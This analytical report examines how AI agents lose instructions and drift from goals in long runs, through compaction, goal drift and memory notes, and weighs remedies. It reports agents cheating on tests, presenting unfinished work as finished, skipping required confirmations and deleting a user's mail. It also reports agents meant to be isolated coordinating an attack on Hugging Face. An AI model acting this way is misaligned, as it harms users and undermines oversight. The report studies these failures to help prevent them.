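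Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so 30% is not an estimate for everyday use. Raising the word limit from 15 to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88%. Compaction may also make agents keep acting when they should end the task. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which used compaction code adapted from OpenClaw, found that this happened more often when agents worked from a summary.

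### Which instructions survive

Prompts that ask a model for a summary often mention instructions, but this does not reliably preserve them. For example, *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the prompt in OpenAI's Codex CLI asks for "constraints, or user preferences".

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used a similar prompt on tasks that took hours. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original or wrapped around it. Summaries written by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

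Across the models, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that drops out has little chance of returning. The models compacted at different rates, so part of the increase may be because the late summaries come mostly from models that drop more rules.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summaries left out 19% of these instructions. They omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its code which feature it is building, but not that it was told to leave a certain folder alone.

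Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with only 17% of instructions surviving on average. Two of their eight compaction set-ups didn't use a language model to write a summary and kept almost nothing. Without these two, the average is about 23%. Many of their test histories also joined separate conversations on similar topics, so an instruction from the first conversation may have seemed out of date by the end. The figure from real sessions is therefore a better guide to coding work, although it comes from a small sample that language models classified.

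### A lost goal and a lost restriction

Losing a goal makes an agent less effective. If the summary had kept Yue's restriction and dropped the cleanup task, her agent would probably have stopped or asked what to do. An agent that loses a restriction can still do its work, and may do it faster because it no longer waits for approval.

Tests that measure only completed work can miss lost instructions. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on Salle and colleagues' tasks no matter how often the harness compacted their runs, even though the summaries dropped rules.

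A lost restriction causes harm only if the agent then does what the restriction forbade. In the program-rebuilding runs, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction can't explain why they began. Training can still prevent harm after an agent loses a rule. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by only 6 percentage points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database, but by 50 points for local rules, such as a $100 spending limit.

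### Drift with the goal still in view

An agent can also gradually depart from a goal that is still in its context window. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of goal drift in *Technical Report*, using a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing text at the start of the context, gave the agent one of two goals, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step of the simulation was one quarter of trading.

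In one test, emails and news stories pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 quarters without ordering it to switch. In another, the system prompt set low emissions as the real goal but told the agent to temporarily pursue profit first. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agent then had ten quarters to return to the real goal.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no pressure or temporary goal. If an agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission companies in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent keeps shares it should have sold after the temporary phase.

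| Model | Score under pressure, with profit as the goal and a plain prompt | Return from the temporary goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No wrong purchases in 240 runs; kept a few old shares in the hardest cases |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost no wrong purchases without added pressure, but kept more old shares after longer phases |
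| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

When the goal was low emissions, the scores under pressure were lower, between 0.25 and 0.37. A prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other greatly reduced drift, whichever goal was assigned. The high scores with the plain prompt may therefore reflect an unclear instruction as well as a failure to follow it. A fund manager told to make money could reasonably think complaints about pollution matter too.

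Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift that followed the temporary phase. When they replaced that phase with one token repeated for the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own actions with random text, drift increased with the number of these examples. The agents may have been continuing the pattern in their context, as Gemini did when it repeated old actions in Pokémon, but the evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations in this last test were not statistically significant.

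### Taking over a run that has already drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them kept almost perfectly to the profit goal over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

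The takeover was harder when the earlier run had included a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters. In that case, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares from GPT-4o mini's run.

A similar situation arises in practice when a developer replaces an agent's model in the middle of a long run, as Andon Labs did at the Stockholm café. However, the pressure test started from a single drifting run, and the results depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, most models that took over returned to the assigned goal, which was to put insured patients first. Drift in that task meant treating the sickest patients first, so the score measures departure from an instruction rather than harm.

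### Remedies for three different failures

An agent can take the same wrong action because it has lost an instruction, gives the instruction too little weight, or is stuck on a subtask. A developer can tell these causes apart by reading the exact text the model received before it acted.

| Failure | Sign in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is gone | The text does not contain it | Keep it in a protected file or message that the harness never summarises |
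| Recent text outweighs the instruction | The text contains it, but the agent follows newer messages or repeats earlier actions | Repeat it regularly near the end of the context |
| A subtask has replaced the goal | The agent continues a step that has already served its purpose | State when the step ends, and have software outside the model limit what the agent can do |

There is good evidence for protecting instructions from compaction. In a test with three models, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept unchanged. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry that the harness could compact. Adding the rule back after every compaction took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Yue's agent wrote her rule in MEMORY.md, a file that survives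 compaction, but only after the deletions.

Users don't always know which instructions to protect. Wang and colleagues had a small second model read every user message, save lasting instructions in a separate list, and add the list to each summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the agent complied 93% to 96% of the time. With summaries alone, it complied about 54% of the time, which is little better than guessing. The second model still missed about one in eight of the rules on what the agent may do, which is the kind of rule Yue had given.

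Repeating an instruction helps when other text outweighs it. In the same two-answer test, the agent followed a rule 59% to 71% of the time when the rule came at the start of a long, uncompacted history, and 94% to 98% of the time when it came at the end of a summary, although the shorter text may also have helped. In the inbox experiment, repeating Yue's instruction after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary could still describe the job as deleting mail, which may explain the remaining deletions.

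Clearer instructions can also help an agent stop pursuing a subtask or a course of action it inherited. Menon and colleagues told agents explicitly that the money available to invest included the value of shares they already held. GPT-5-mini then followed the assigned goal consistently, but most other models improved little or not at all.

Permissions enforced by software can limit the damage even if the agent has the wrong goal. According to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, for example, Anthropic's Claude can send email without approval only if the user allows it. During the Bun port, Sumner restricted his agents' use of git after they interfered with one another's work. If Yue's agent had been able to read mail but not archive or delete it, her inbox would have been safe whether or not the summary kept her instruction. Such a limit cannot bring an agent back to its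 goal, and it covers only actions that someone thought to restrict. It also takes the user's time, since Yue would have had to approve the deletions herself, though she had intended to do that anyway.

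## Whether stronger models remove these failures

Many of the models in these cases have successors, which may no longer show some of the failures. The clearest way to find out is to run an old and a new model in the same harness. In most of the long runs, the model, tools and prompt all changed together, so the best comparisons come from shorter tests.

### More room to search

In Anthropic's BrowseComp tests, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% when given a larger compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models' gains could come from better searching or from better summaries. Anthropic reports no run in which one model searched and another summarised, so these results don't separate the two explanations.

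The BrowseComp-Plus test measures the effect of the memory folder alone. With the folder, Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 60.4% to 67.2%, so the folder prevented about one in six failures. Files could still help a model that gained nothing from more compaction. Anthropic does not report this comparison for the Opus models, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would benefit more or less from the folder.

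Other parts of the set-up also affect scores. Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp in one configuration and 61.6% when it could filter tool results with code before reading them. Cheating had a smaller effect. Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% in a revised system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes.

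### Better writers and better readers

Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, varied which model wrote the notes and which used them. The test used one conversation of 419 turns and 152 questions about it. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna (an OpenAI model unrelated to the store manager) each built notes with two memory products. Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation, and Zep arranges them in a graph. Each model then answered the questions from every set of notes. The table gives the share of correct answers for the weakest and strongest models.

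| Notes written by | Questions answered by | Zep | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Opus 5.5 | 45% | 84% |
| Opus 5.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 89% |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | 87% | 95% |

Using a better model to write the notes helped more than using a better model to read them, because a reader can't recover a fact the writer left out. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) found a similar effect with other models. Most readers did better with notes by GPT-5.6 Luna than with notes by Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash. But a newer model does not always write better notes. In Peng's test, all three readers scored 3 or 4 points lower with GPT-6 Luna's Mem0 notes than with GPT-4o-mini's. The difference is only about five questions, and Peng ran each combination once.

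Peng also left the conversation in a file for the models to search. In Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini almost never opened the file and scored 29%. In the same harness, GPT-6 Luna scored 91% and Opus 5.5 scored 97%. This looks like a retrieval failure that stronger models have nearly overcome when the prompt names the file and tells them to answer from it, as Peng's did. When Luna managed the store, it had to consult its handbook without such a prompt.

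The stronger models also gained less from a memory product. Mem0 beat reading the whole conversation only with GPT-4o-mini, by 78% to 74%. With Opus 5.5, both methods scored 95%, but building the Mem0 notes alone cost $25.88, compared with $17.84 for answering every question from the full text. Reading the full text was possible only because the conversation fit in the context window, and the record of a run lasting weeks would not fit.

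### Improvement from one task to the next

It is easier for an agent to recall a conversation than to get better at a job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents improve in six fields, including software engineering and sales forecasting. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it runs fewer. Halfway through, some tables get new names, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

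The researchers ran each agent with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start for every question. They calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that improves from 40% to 55%, with a maximum of 100%, has a gain of 25% because it improved by 15 of the 60 points available. The table compares keeping the full history in the context window with keeping a notepad that the model writes.

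| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

More capable models did not reliably learn more. Gemini 3 Flash gained more than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus 4.7 gained no more than Sonnet 4.6, although the margins of error for the two Claude models overlap. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Two of the three models with results for both the notepad and the full history did worse with the notepad, which suggests that the notes left out something useful.

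These sequences contain only tens of tasks, and the models predate the summer of 2026. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 was the first model to turn wrong answers into checked rules probably comes from the same database task. If so, at least one later model does better than they did.

### Lessons that reach too far

A model can also write down a real instruction and then apply it too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks, such as a large payment run.

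Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Much of the error arose when the notes were written, since 93% of 599 notes were broader than what the user had said. But agents given the original conversation instead of a note still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases, so more accurate notes would solve only part of the problem.

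The results for newer models are mixed. In another experiment, agents first updated outdated software tests, which was the right fix, and kept notes on how they did it. They then received programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely changed Fable 5's. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, cheating increased more in the stronger ones.

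Fable 5 did badly in a different test, in which models wrote notes about giving stricter criticism after conversations with users who had suffered from uncritical feedback. With these notes, Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46%. Without notes, no model did this more than 4% of the time. Liang and colleagues chose tasks to which the notes should not apply and loaded the notes automatically, so these rates do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

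### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the ratio of the human baseline's actions to the agent's, squared, with a maximum of 100%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25%.

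ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
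| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses scores from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

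Astra's results show that even a very strong model can depend heavily on what the harness keeps. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, so the results do not show that the model needed them explained. Other harnesses are built for a particular game. With one of these, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports.

It is also unclear which part of the Provider Adapter helped. If the "none" setting really switches off private reasoning, keeping that reasoning cannot explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so Astra's score on the Standard harness may partly reflect an unfamiliar setup. Squaring the score also makes a modest loss of efficiency look large. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%.

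The model also affects the score. In the official harness, every model scored below 1% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at high effort in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and Astra scored 54.8% at high effort in September, though companies may define "high" differently. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the two scores come from different harnesses as well as different models.

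A better harness may also make up for a weaker model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program's predictions against the record of play. This can reveal a false rule, much as a failing test reveals a false progress note. ARC Prize has not verified the score, and the researchers reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. In a separate test, Astra could run code and wrote a similar checking program itself.

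### Failures by model generation

The table combines these tests with the longer cases.

| Failure | Change with newer models | Evidence | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early near the context limit | Removed in Claude | Anthropic dropped its resets | No published measurements |
| Abandoning a simulated business early | Removed among the leading models | Current Vending-Bench scores leave no room for early collapses | The new version has better memory tools |
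| Losing facts in compaction | Probably reduced | BrowseComp scores rose from 43% to 84% | Newer models also search better |
| Dropping rules from summaries | Reduced | GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of three rules on average, and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 | The models come from different companies |
| Filling files with useless notes | Reduced | Claude's Pokémon files fell from 31 to 10 | One run of each model, at different points in the game |
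| Selling at a loss in a real shop | Reduced | Project Vend's second phase had few loss-making weeks | Anthropic also changed the tools and rules |
| Drifting from a goal under pressure | Reduced | Newer models kept to the profit goal, but most continued another model's drift | One simulated fund |
| Not opening the right file | Reduced when the prompt names the file | Scores in Claude Code rose from 29% to 97%, but Luna overlooked its handbook | A short conversation is easier to search than a store's records |
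| Applying a lesson too widely | Mixed | Notes barely affected Fable 5's cheating but made it reject sound arguments | The researchers chose tasks outside the notes' scope |
| Presenting unfinished features as finished | Unchanged in kind | Opus 4.6 delivered a record button that recorded nothing | The task changed along with the model |
| Learning little from task to task | No clear change up to Opus 4.7 | Gains on Continual Learning Bench do not follow general ability | Short sequences of tasks |
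| Following false notes | Not measured | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the Tea, and Fable 5 recorded the wrong game title | Nobody has counted false notes by model |

None of these rows compares an old and a new model in the same harness over several weeks. The strongest evidence of improvement comes from short tests. The long runs show which failures matter in practice, but not what caused them.

### Fading failures or longer tasks

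Some of this evidence suggests that notes fail because models lack general ability. A model has to understand its task and judge what will matter later to write a useful note, and it must then recognise the situation in which the note applies. A model that does these things better should keep better notes without any separate mechanism for learning. Consistent with this view, Anthropic's context resets became "dead weight" once newer models no longer stopped early.

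The opposing view is that people give stronger models longer and harder tasks, and the failures return on those tasks. For example, Opus 4.6 needed Anthropic's evaluator for web applications on fewer tasks than Opus 4.5 did, but still needed it for tasks at the new limit of its ability.

A newer model can be less likely to lose a fact in each summary but more likely to lose it by the end of a longer task. Suppose, for illustration, that an older model has a 1% chance of losing a given fact in each summary and writes 100 summaries. The fact has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving. A newer model halves the chance of loss to 0.5% per summary, but its task needs 400 summaries, so the fact's chance of surviving falls to 0.995^400, or about 13%. To keep the overall risk about the same, the chance of loss per summary has to fall as fast as the number of summaries grows.

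Some losses may also persist because nobody can know in advance what a later step will need. A stronger model can guess better, but it cannot recover what the harness has deleted. Repeated rewriting may add to the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which a model repeatedly consolidated an agent's notes. The notes helped at first, but later they made the agent perform worse than it did with no notes.

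The evidence that failures fade with stronger models is better controlled, but it mostly concerns tasks that fit in a few context windows. The evidence that they return includes recent models in real use, such as Luna with Opus 4.8 and the Stockholm café with GPT-5.5, but no older model ran those businesses for comparison. A fairer test would run old and new models in the same harness for one day, ten days and a hundred days, and count how often each repeats a mistake it has already recorded.

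### Hours in the tests, weeks in practice

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task agents can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so tasks that take weeks are far outside the range it can measure reliably.

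Human working time is also a poor guide to how much an agent must remember. Pokémon Red takes an average person about 26 hours, but Opus 4.5 spent roughly 200,000 steps on it without finishing. By contrast, a programming task that takes a person several hours may fit in one context window, in which case an agent can succeed without notes.

Success rates on tasks that take hours can't simply be multiplied to predict success on tasks that take weeks. Four working weeks contain 160 hours, or ten stretches of 16. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing each stretch, independently of the others, it would have about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of completing all ten. The actual chance could be much higher if the agent finds and corrects its mistakes, or lower if it passes false notes from each stretch to the next, and METR's time horizons do not measure either effect.

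### Memory shared among agents

Lacking lasting memory did not stop OpenAI agents from attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Shared messages can work like notes because they let one agent use what another has learned, even if neither agent's weights change. The number of messages alone does not show how much the attack depended on them. But the incident is strong evidence against the claim that missing memory keeps present systems from causing serious harm, since an attack that takes days needs records that last only days. It is much weaker evidence that agents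 could pursue a plan for months while people tried to stop them, because they would also have to keep their records accurate and adapt to the resistance.
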